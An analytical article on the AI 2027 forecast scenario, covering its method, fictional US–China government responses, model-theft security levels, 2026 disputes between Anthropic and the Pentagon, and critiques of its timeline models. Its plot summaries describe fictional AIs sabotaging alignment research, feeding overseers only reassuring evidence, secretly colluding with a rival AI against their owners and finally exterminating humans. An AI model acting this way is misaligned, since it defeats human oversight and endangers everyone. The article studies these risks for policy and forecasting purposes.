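# The AI 2027 scenario and its account of national-security involvement in AGI

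## What AI 2027 says governments will do

*AI 2027* is a forecast about artificial intelligence, written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, published it on 3 April 2025. The story runs from mid-2025 to shortly after 2030 and follows the United States and China as they race to build machines that outperform people at every kind of mental work. Within about a year in the story, the White House, the Pentagon and the American intelligence agencies go from buying the leading AI company's services to sitting on the committee that runs it.

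### Authors and method

Four of the five authors supplied the content of AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI until 2024. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen had founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. The fifth author, the blogger Scott Alexander, volunteered to rewrite the text in a livelier style, and "the fun parts of the text are his", according to the project's *About Us* page.

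In 2021, Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, covering the years to 2026, which predicted American restrictions on AI chip exports, among other things. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, praises that scenario's record but notes that the US government imposed the restrictions in late 2022, well over a year before the mid-2024 date Kokotajlo had predicted.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and that after reaching an ending they scrapped the draft and began again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The exercises are loose role-playing games in which each player announces what their actor would do and what effect it would have. If others object, the group argues briefly and the facilitators decide. A typical game lasts four hours, has 8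 to 14 players, and opens in April 2027, when an American company has automated coding and China has stolen its model. Players have included researchers at the big AI companies, congressional staffers and journalists. The AI Futures Project based both of the story's endings partly on what tends to happen in these games.

The account of government behaviour therefore summarises what informed players think officials would do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what officials have done. The games' outcomes also vary. In some, governments stay "asleep at the wheel" and the leading company keeps the power, in others someone invades Taiwan, and a few end in a world war.

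AI 2027 states its goal as "predictive accuracy". It considers its forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because that part could extend existing trends in computing power and test scores. 2027 was its most likely year for the breakthrough, not its median estimate. It estimates that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story.

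### From customer to co-manager

The leading AI companies in the scenario are the fictional OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at the level of skilled humans, and then superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. It is delegating the research to a series of AI models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, each of which speeds up work on the next.

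AI 2027 measures how much AI speeds up AI research with an "AI R&D progress multiplier", the number of times faster a company makes algorithmic progress with AI help than without it. Agent-1 reaches 1.5 in early 2026, so a week of research yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which AI 2027 estimates account for about half of all AI progress. The other half comes from added computing power, or compute, which keeps growing at its normal pace. A tenfold multiplier therefore makes overall progress only about five times faster.

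In AI 2027, the Chinese government acts before the US government. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its best models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. The General Secretary starts to nationalise AI research, brings the country's AI companies together under DeepCent's leadership, and sends over 80% of new chips to a guarded zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Chinese intelligence also prepares to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. The agencies expect to succeed only once, so the leadership is unsure whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model.

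The American government's first step comes in late 2026, when the Pentagon contracts OpenBrain directly for cyber operations, data analysis and research, though its procurement rules slow the work. The original text specifies an "Other Transaction" agreement, a flexible type of defence contract, with a top-priority rating. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a note that they are not at all confident in this detail and chose it to be concrete. The government later uses the contract to impose security rules on OpenBrain and eventually to gain a share in running the company.

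By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic research. The company keeps the model from the public, and only 200 of its staff and 50 government officials know its full capabilities: 15 from the White House, ten each from the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the civilian cybersecurity agency, and five from the government's AI Safety Institute. Several people inside the project are also spying for China, often under coercion.

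In February, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the AI Safety Institute. It does so out of self-interest, because its leaders believe that only the executive branch could stop them. AI 2027 describes Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed to do so. Agent-2's hacking ability catches the officials' attention. It is slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, but thousands of copies can work at once. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expects that AI in general will frighten people with hacking before it frightens them with biological weapons, partly because the models are improving so quickly at coding. In the story, AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities.

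A staffer then writes the President a memo setting out options from business as usual to full nationalisation. The President's advisers, who come from the technology industry, tell him that nationalising OpenBrain would destroy what makes it valuable. The President only adds security requirements to the Pentagon contract.

The requirements come too late to stop China from stealing the weights of Agent-2 that same month. OpenBrain notices the theft and tells the White House, and the President puts military and intelligence personnel on the company's security team. He also authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. The attacks do no serious immediate damage because China has moved 40% of its AI compute into the Tianwan zone and cut the site off from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

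In March OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which codes better than any human engineer. By May the President and his advisers have seen an early version and agree that AGI is probably imminent, but they disagree about what that implies, and most other officials still underestimate the pace. The government falls back on a familiar response and tightens security. Everyone working on OpenBrain's models must hold a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one, but the company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, some people with suspect political views, and some who sympathise with AI safety concerns, the last group for fear that they might talk to the press. One spy remains despite these measures. Allied governments learn nothing about Agent-3. OpenBrain had promised to show Britain's AI Security Institute its models before deployment, but it defined deployment as release to outside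 customers, and it has not released Agent-3 to any.

In July, rival American companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain, but the President already supports OpenBrain. OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and sells a cheaper version of Agent-3 to the public. Polls show that 60% of the public disapproves of the company and 25% approves.

August is the month in which the White House grasps what is happening. The multiplier stands at 25 for OpenBrain and 10 for DeepCent, which is two months behind. Defence officials wonder whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and the President asks whether the models are really on America's side. OpenBrain assures him that they are fully obedient. The government restricts chip exports further, wiretaps OpenBrain's employees (which exposes the last spy), and gives its closest intelligence partners limited access to Agent-3. It also draws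 up plans it hopes not to use:

- The President could invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA), a law that lets him direct private industry for national defence, to take the datacentres of trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. Its share of world compute would rise from 20% to 50%, against 10% for DeepCent.
- The Pentagon prepares physical attacks on Chinese datacentres as a last resort.
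- A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI escapes human control. Its members fear above all that such an AI might ally itself with a foreign power, and they agree with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for datacentres.
- Diplomats sketch an arms control treaty. Large datacentres are hard to hide and nuclear treaties offer a starting point, but officials would sooner lengthen America's lead. China, which is losing, has good reason to want a treaty, and its approaches lead nowhere.

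### The leaked memo and the committee

Agent-4 arrives in September. A single copy does AI research better than any human, and 300,000 copies together speed up algorithmic progress about 50-fold, so OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress every week. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning it has goals other than those its developers intended. AI 2027 attributes this to its training, which mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and, outside a few fields with checkable answers, could not distinguish honest answers from those that only looked honest.

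OpenBrain's safety researchers see only hints of this. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment work, as if the original had been sabotaging it. Tools that read the model's internal activity keep flagging deception and takeover, sometimes during unrelated tasks. But these tools raise false alarms, and AI systems often respond strangely to small changes. The researchers write a memo asking the company to shelve Agent-4 and return to Agent-3 until they know more.

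In October someone leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress subpoenas administration officials, executives and researchers. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AGI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The White House was already growing nervous about misalignment, job losses and OpenBrain's power. It expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee, a joint management body of company leaders and several government employees. It also considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea when the company's employees protest. Alexander describes the result as a "defense-contractor-like relationship", short of full nationalisation.

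The committee must first decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The worried researchers argue that years of progress are passing in weeks, that the whole project now depends on a system that may be working against it, and that continuing to trust it risks an AI takeover. Their opponents correctly answer that the evidence is inconclusive, and they add that DeepCent is two months behind. At this speed, a two-month lead equals several years of algorithmic research at the old human pace, and a pause would lose that lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project or negotiate a last-minute treaty. The AI Futures Project's *Summary* points out that the committee members would also personally lose a lot of power by slowing down.

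The committee gets a choice partly by luck. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would catch a model like Agent-4, in which case there would be no memo to leak and officials would have no particular reason to vote.

### Two votes of six to four

AI 2027 splits into two endings at this point. Its authors first wrote the "race" ending, which seemed most plausible to them, then added the "slowdown" ending to show how humans might stay in control from the same starting point. They don't recommend either course.

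In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick retraining removes the warning signs without fixing the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and by November Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of people. It ensures that the committee sees only reassuring evidence. China, now three months behind and alarmed by its own researchers' warnings about misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause. Most Americans favour negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees with them.

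From then on, the US government relies on Agent-5 a little more each month. Cabinet members, military commanders and senior members of Congress consult it for hours a day. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. The Chinese AI makes the same claim about the United States to leaders in Beijing, and the two systems have secretly agreed to support each other against their owners. In 2029 they broker a peace under which both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which inherits the aims of both systems. By mid-2030 its factories need the land people live on, and it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts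 down the survivors.

In the scenario's other ending, the vote is also 6–4, but for slowing down, because of fears of misalignment and heavy public pressure. OpenBrain cuts the channel through which copies of Agent-4 share memories, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and questions the copies separately. The copies contradict one another, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. It builds a replacement, Safer-1, that reasons in plain English its overseers can read. Safer-1 speeds up research less than Agent-4 did, with a multiplier of 20 rather than 70.

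The government now carries out the August plan to protect its shrinking lead. The President uses the DPA to close the AGI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. This works because the companies' leaders consent, accept token payments and join the merged project. AI 2027 had noted that the August plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if chief executives resisted, so this ending depends on a deal among people who stand to gain seats on the Oversight Committee. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. All members must approve any change to the rules the AI follows, and each can read the others' conversations with it, so that no member can secretly use the AI against the rest.

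Slowing down has let DeepCent catch up. In December 2027 China wants a mutual slowdown and is considering war if it cannot get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a shared international project and an inspection agency. According to the AI Futures Project, the obstacle is mainly political, because neither government wants to seem to give in and neither believes the technical checks would expose cheating. They reach no agreement, and two months later the President chooses to race for outright victory.

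Safer-4, a superintelligence that obeys the committee, arrives in April 2028. The Chinese AI, still misaligned, offers it a private bargain, and the two negotiate a treaty that both governments accept. By 2030 an AI-assisted coup has removed the Chinese Communist Party, and a world government has formed under United Nations branding but evidently under American control. Poverty is gone, and many diseases have cures. AI 2027 leaves open whether democracy survives. The committee allows a mostly fair presidential election in 2028, but its members hold the real power, and the scenario treats it as plausible either that they give it up or that they keep it for good. In an interview with the legal publication Lawfare two weeks after publication (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*), Kokotajlo said more flatly that the oversight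 committee "ends up in control". Alexander calls the arrangement "technofeudalism".

### What both endings have in common

The two endings of AI 2027 differ mainly in whether engineers manage to align the AI. Governments act much the same way in both because they learn of advances late. The public already finds out what companies have built internally some months afterward, and once AI research is automated, the same delay covers far more progress. At Agent-4's pace, three months of secrecy would in theory hide more than a decade of ordinary algorithmic progress. The 50 informed officials know more than the public but are still repeatedly surprised.

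Secrecy then works against the government that imposed it. In May the security rules push out the employees most likely to raise an alarm, and Congress and the public become involved only after a leak in October. Public pressure is one of the two reasons the committee slows down in the better ending, and the first improvement after that comes when outside researchers arrive.

In both endings, leaders pass up the chance of a treaty while each side still has something to trade. AIs later negotiate an agreement, which in the race ending serves only the AIs. The Summary draws from this the general rule that a race to superintelligence ends "in war, a deal, or effective surrender". Kokotajlo told Lawfare that war could very easily have come instead.

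Ten committee members make the decision, and if two of them changed their minds, the race ending would become the slowdown ending. This concentration of power depends on the assumption that one American company is clearly ahead, which has become less plausible. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) says that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and it gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. Under those conditions, a contract with one company would give Washington influence over only part of the frontier, and the rivals would have much more to lose by selling their compute.

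## Model theft, state control and the race with China: are the claims plausible?

AI 2027 depends on three claims about security: that China can steal the best American model, that Washington takes control of the company that built it late and in small steps, and that China merges its own AI companies into one project that stays a few months behind. Events up to December 2026 provide some evidence on each.

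### Stealing a model

In the scenario, OpenBrain, a leading American company, cannot stop a determined state from copying its model weights. The AI Futures Project measures protection on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a developer can keep out. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, predicts when OpenBrain would reach each level.

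| Level | Attacker the developer can keep out | Attacker's resources | OpenBrain's weights in AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000, several days | Already passed |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making low-priority attacks | Up to $10,000, several weeks | Early 2026 |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million, several months, about 10 people | Mid-2026 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by state agencies | Up to $10 million, about a year, about 100 people | Spring 2027, after the theft |
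| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people | Needs about 12 months of top-priority government effort |

Dean counts a company as having reached a security level for its weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping that level's kind of attacker from copying them within two months. OpenBrain is at SL3 when Chinese intelligence steals its weights, so by definition it has no assurance against a state. After it reaches SL4, a similar theft would take more than three months, but a top-priority Chinese operation might still succeed.

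Dean's argument is mainly about incentives. In late 2024 about 1,000 people at a leading company could work with the weights every day, and restricting their access would have slowed research. Secrecy also offered less advantage while Chinese developers were releasing free models close to the best American ones. Dean expected companies to accept this slowdown only in 2026, once their models sped up research enough for a thief to gain a lasting advantage.

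Dean also anonymously polled security professionals at workshops on AI security. They largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030, and that companies would probably need government help to reach SL5. People who attend such workshops may worry about theft more than their colleagues do, and their answers are opinions about the future. The polls are better evidence that companies are vulnerable than that a theft would happen in February 2027.

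Real companies have fallen behind OpenBrain in security, by the scenario authors' own assessment. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in August that Anthropic and OpenAI did not merit SL3, the rating OpenBrain has by mid-2026, because neither was yet secure against current AI agents. They found it unclear how RAND's scale should count such agents, and said the companies might do better on protecting weights alone. The scenario depends on the theft of weights, so their judgment supports it only indirectly.

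Research ideas are harder to protect than model weights. Dean estimates that an attacker would need to take about two terabytes to steal a model, but only a kilobyte of text to steal a valuable algorithmic insight, which staff can carry in their heads. (Dean calls this a millionfold difference, but the figures imply a factor of about two billion.) A later RAND report reaches the same conclusion and proposes five separate security levels for insights, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise.

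Dean estimates how many employees might be passing on secrets by starting from the Manhattan Project, where roughly 0.5% of the most important staff were spies, and raising the rate to 1% for 2026. That would mean about 20 informants among the roughly 2,000 people with sensitive knowledge at one company. The 0.5% figure comes from a single wartime project, so it shows that infiltration is possible but is weak evidence of its scale today.

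Chinese companies can also learn from American models without stealing them, by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors.

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, even if the company never released it, while someone who distils a model gets only an imitation and must be able to query the original. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 secret, so DeepCent could not have distilled it. A company at SL5 could still lose part of its lead through the products it sells, because RAND's levels do not cover what a customer can learn from a model's answers.

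### How Washington takes control

Governments can control an AI company to different degrees. As a customer, a government can put conditions in a contract, but the company can refuse them and lose the business. Under the Defense Production Act (DPA), the company has to obey, but its owners and managers stay in place. Under soft nationalisation, the owners also stay, but officials help run the company, as they do on the scenario's Oversight Committee. Under full nationalisation, the state owns the company. In AI 2027, the US government goes from contract terms to soft nationalisation in about a year. It uses the DPA only in the slowdown ending and never fully nationalises OpenBrain.

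The Pentagon awarded AI contracts earlier than in the scenario, and to more companies. OpenBrain gets its contract in late 2026 in the scenario, whereas the Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in July 2025, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. Anthropic's agreement was for two years and up to $200 million, and American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024.

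A dispute soon followed over what the Pentagon could do with Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

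On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports.

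Courts have since reached different conclusions. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She pointed out that using the DPA would have meant treating the company as essential to national security, days before the government declared it a threat. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

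The dispute supports the scenario's view that the government can use a defence contract to pressure a company, and that officials would consider using the DPA. But the Pentagon was demanding fewer limits on how it could use a model, and did not ask for a role in running the company. It could also turn to other suppliers, which Washington can hardly do in the scenario because OpenBrain is far ahead.

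AI 2027 dismisses the courts as too slow to stop OpenBrain or the executive, and the case partly supports this. Lin blocked the federal ban within weeks, in March, but ruled on the merits only in late August. At that pace, a similar suit filed when China steals Agent-2 would be decided about a month before Agent-4 arrives.

A second confrontation came in June 2026, over Anthropic's Fable 5. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says that AI 2027 predicted "something like the fight over Fable". Anthropic released Fable on 9 June as a version of its Mythos model for general use, with stronger safeguards. According to a source close to the company, cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

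Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, sent officials a report about a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called the administration. On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, and that evening it issued an export control directive that barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models. To comply, the company had to switch them off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

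Anthropic said the demonstration revealed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed the company for dismissing the problem instead of fixing it or pausing access.

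In late June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Fortune, 2026), but Fable still needed approval from the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls. In return, the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that the department can restore the controls, and that OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

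Alexander's comparison is fair, at least regarding the cause. In April 2025 he wrote that if AI mastered cyberwarfare, the government would face intense pressure to intervene, though it probably wouldn't fully nationalise the companies. The rule on foreign employees also resembles the scenario's security clearances, which push some non-Americans out of OpenBrain.

Actual events differed from the scenario, however. In the scenario's July 2027, the government lets OpenBrain sell a cheaper version of Agent-3 even though outside testers have found it extremely dangerous in the hands of would-be bioweapon makers. The real government forced a less capable model offline three days after its release. Kokotajlo has described the government in AI 2027 as incompetent and captured by corporate lobbyists. In 2026 Washington clashed openly with one of the leading companies twice, although other companies'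 calls helped bring on the second clash.

"Late and by degrees" is therefore only half right. Officials knew that Fable was coming and acted only after its release, which fits the scenario's portrayal of a reactive government. But they then went much further in one day than the fictional White House does in months, and within three weeks they had reversed most of it. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would now have to go through the administration first, and another source called this "a de-facto licensing regime". Even a strict version of that regime would mostly control releases, whereas Agent-4 does its damage inside OpenBrain, which never releases it.

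### China's central project

In AI 2027, China starts to centralise its AI research in mid-2026, and the combined effort soon has almost half of the country's AI compute. The theft of Agent-2 then helps DeepCent narrow OpenBrain's lead from six months to two.

Lifland and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that this centralisation had not happened. They say they are not China experts, but think they would probably have heard if the Communist Party had consolidated the AI companies and made compute a top priority. They estimate that the world as a whole has moved at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At that rate, an event due in mid-2026 would come two to six months late, so the prediction has failed on its original schedule but could still come true on a delayed one.

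AI 2027's other figures for China have held up better. Its authors still think 12% is a reasonable estimate of China's share of world AI compute, though they are unsure of the current amount. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Chinese models are about four months behind. The authors suspect the real gap is larger, because a four-month gap would mean China already had a model comparable to an early version of Mythos, which they doubt. Distillation could help explain the discrepancy if it raises test scores more than it raises underlying ability.

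If China has not centralised its effort, it probably has nothing like the scenario's Tianwan zone, which by February 2027 holds the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100 AI chips. Without such a zone, several later events become less likely. The zone protects DeepCent from American cyberattacks, and scattered companies would probably be easier to sabotage. A shortage of chips also makes theft less useful, and is the main reason DeepCent moves at only half of OpenBrain's pace even with Agent-2. The strongest argument against pausing Agent-4 is that China is only two months behind. If the gap were four months or more, the Oversight Committee could pause for longer without OpenBrain losing its lead.

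The blogger SE Gyges objects to how the plot treats OpenBrain's competitors. American rivals drop out of the story, and in the slowdown ending OpenBrain gets most of their compute. Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings, and only American AI is ever aligned. SE Gyges argues that this turns AI safety and American victory into the same goal, and that the story reads like a business plan for OpenAI. SE Gyges adds that many readers take it as a warning about losing to China. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance, who had read AI 2027, whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know, partly because China might not do the same.

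A published reply to SE Gyges, written independently of the AI Futures Project, argues that the rivals still exist but matter less because their models are weaker, and that the government could merge the companies as equals. It also points out that in the race ending, American AI is misaligned and everyone dies, so an American victory does not make anyone safe. Another reader was encouraged that Vance did not rule out a pause, given that American officials had been talking about competition with China for years before AI 2027.

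The reply is right about the race ending, but it does not fully answer the objection. In that ending China is alarmed about misalignment and asks for a pause, so a third ending in which China slows down first and aligns its AI would follow naturally, but AI 2027 does not include one. Events also support SE Gyges on the American rivals. OpenAI took up work with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and other companies' calls preceded the action against Fable.

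### What the tabletop exercises can show

The tabletop exercises behind AI 2027 are more relevant to some of the three claims than to others. A typical game starts after China has stolen the American model, so it can't be evidence that such a theft will happen. It also can't test whether China will centralise its AI effort before then.

The games are better at showing how decisions affect one another. For example, a player may want to pause but find that a small lead makes this too risky, or may tighten secrecy and find that nobody is left to warn of danger. If different groups keep running into the same problem, planners have reason to prepare for it.

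How often something happens in the games doesn't show how likely it is, though. The players share assumptions about AI, the facilitators settle disputes, and each group starts from much the same position, so the 25 or so games are not independent observations. The company researchers, congressional staff and journalists who have taken part also have no special knowledge of how leaders in Beijing make decisions. And a game with so few players has to leave out most of the people who could affect events. In 2026 a cloud provider's report and a district judge's ruling both changed how Washington dealt with Anthropic, but a small game could easily have included neither the provider nor the judge.

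## When AGI might arrive: the forecasts and their critics

In AI 2027, AI takes over coding in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year (the mode), but their medians, the years by which they saw a 50% chance, were later. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2026 to some time after 2050. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, according to quotations collected by the forecasting company FutureSearch. The medians are later than the mode because AI could take decades longer than expected but can't arrive much sooner than 2027. An uneventful 2027 would therefore count against the scenario but barely contradict Lifland's forecast.

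The authors have forecast several milestones over time, and their dates are only comparable within one milestone:

- A superhuman coder does any coding task that a leading company's best engineer can do, 30 times faster, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per engineer on 5% of its compute.
- An Automated Coder is slightly weaker. A company that had one would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs.
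- A superhuman AI researcher can replace a company's human researchers as well, including in deciding which experiments to run.
- A top-expert-dominating AI matches or beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The authors use this as their definition of AGI in charts of their forecasts.

### The April 2025 model

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. Both rely on "time horizons", a measure introduced by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds at a given rate. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three and a half months since 2024, though the faster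 figure rested on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

Their simpler method extends this trend until it reaches the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Real work has vaguer instructions and less feedback than METR's tasks, and the people METR timed were often new to the code. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would have to handle real projects that take about six months, and converted this to ten years on METR's tasks, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's figure was six weeks. The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and shortens the whole timeline because AI increasingly helps with the research. Both forecasters got a median of 2027.

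Lifland preferred the other method, which explicitly accounts for the gap between tests and real work. It starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems, and adds time for each remaining difficulty. Lifland allowed 18 months for AI to handle month-long projects, three for large codebases, six for working without ready-made feedback, about seven for speed and cost, and about nine for everything else. These add up to roughly three and a half years at the 2024 pace of progress, before counting any speedup from AI. His median with this method was 2028, and Jurkovic's was 2027. Three professional forecasters who used it had a median of 2032.

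Few of these numbers come from data. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the model's code. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) objects mainly to the assumed shape of the time-horizon trend. Lifland gave 45% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

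If the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes a fraction r of the previous one, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

T + rT + r²T + … = T / (1 − r).

With the model's values, T = 4.5 months and r = 0.9, the total is 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever its starting value.

Assuming that each doubling is faster than the last shortens the forecast considerably. Growing from 15 minutes to ten working years (20,000 hours) takes about 16 doublings. They would take about six years at a constant 4.5 months each, but only 37 months if they shrink. If AI had started at 15 nanoseconds, sixty billion times lower, it would need 36 more doublings, but these would add only eight months. A Reddit user tried this starting point in the full simulation, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035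 because the simulation also includes the slower curves.

Lifland and Jurkovic argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubts this because AI learns from examples, and there are far fewer examples of very long tasks. In a later exchange, titotal pointed out that on the curve, AI goes from tasks that take 1,000 working years to tasks that take 10,000 in about five weeks, too soon for much new compute or data to become available.

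Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). They defended the superexponential curve, and Lifland said he should have given it more than 45%. He argued that an AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, and that the horizon can become infinite in finite time only if the doublings get shorter. This is a good reason to expect some acceleration eventually, but it doesn't support making each doubling 10% shorter or starting the acceleration in 2025. Those two choices largely determine the date.

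The AI 2027 forecasters conceded a bug in how their code estimated the speedup of research by AI. If AI sped up research 1.1 times at the start and 8.5 times at the end, the speedup halfway should have been 1.9, but the code made it 3.1. Fixing this alone delayed the median forecast for a superhuman coder by nine months. With all the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted, plus a few of the forecasters' own, Lifland's median in the simpler method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

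titotal also found that a widely shared graph of "AI 2027's prediction" did not come from the model. Its caption had each doubling getting 15% easier, where the model used 10%, and it left out METR's two earliest data points. The authors agreed that the graph was misleading and apologised. The error still matters for judging the forecast. By early 2026 time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a genuine run of the model that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve.

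titotal offers no rival date, and shows instead that six plausible curves through the same data put superhuman coders anywhere from within a year to never. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked that part of the critique. They disagree about what to do with so much uncertainty: titotal advises against basing life decisions on such models, while the authors reply that people who ignore them still have to guess.

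### Longer forecasts, then shorter ones

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | AGI | 2029 | About 2032 |
| Winter 2025–26 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

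In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full coding automation three to five years later. With Lifland's central values, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated, partly because the old model had ignored that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Another year came from counting the compute that experiments need, and one more from slower projected growth in compute and staff. Only about seven months came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected. Most of the delay therefore came from the authors correcting their reasoning. The new model was still sensitive to how time horizons were assumed to grow. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, assuming purely exponential growth delayed the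 Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

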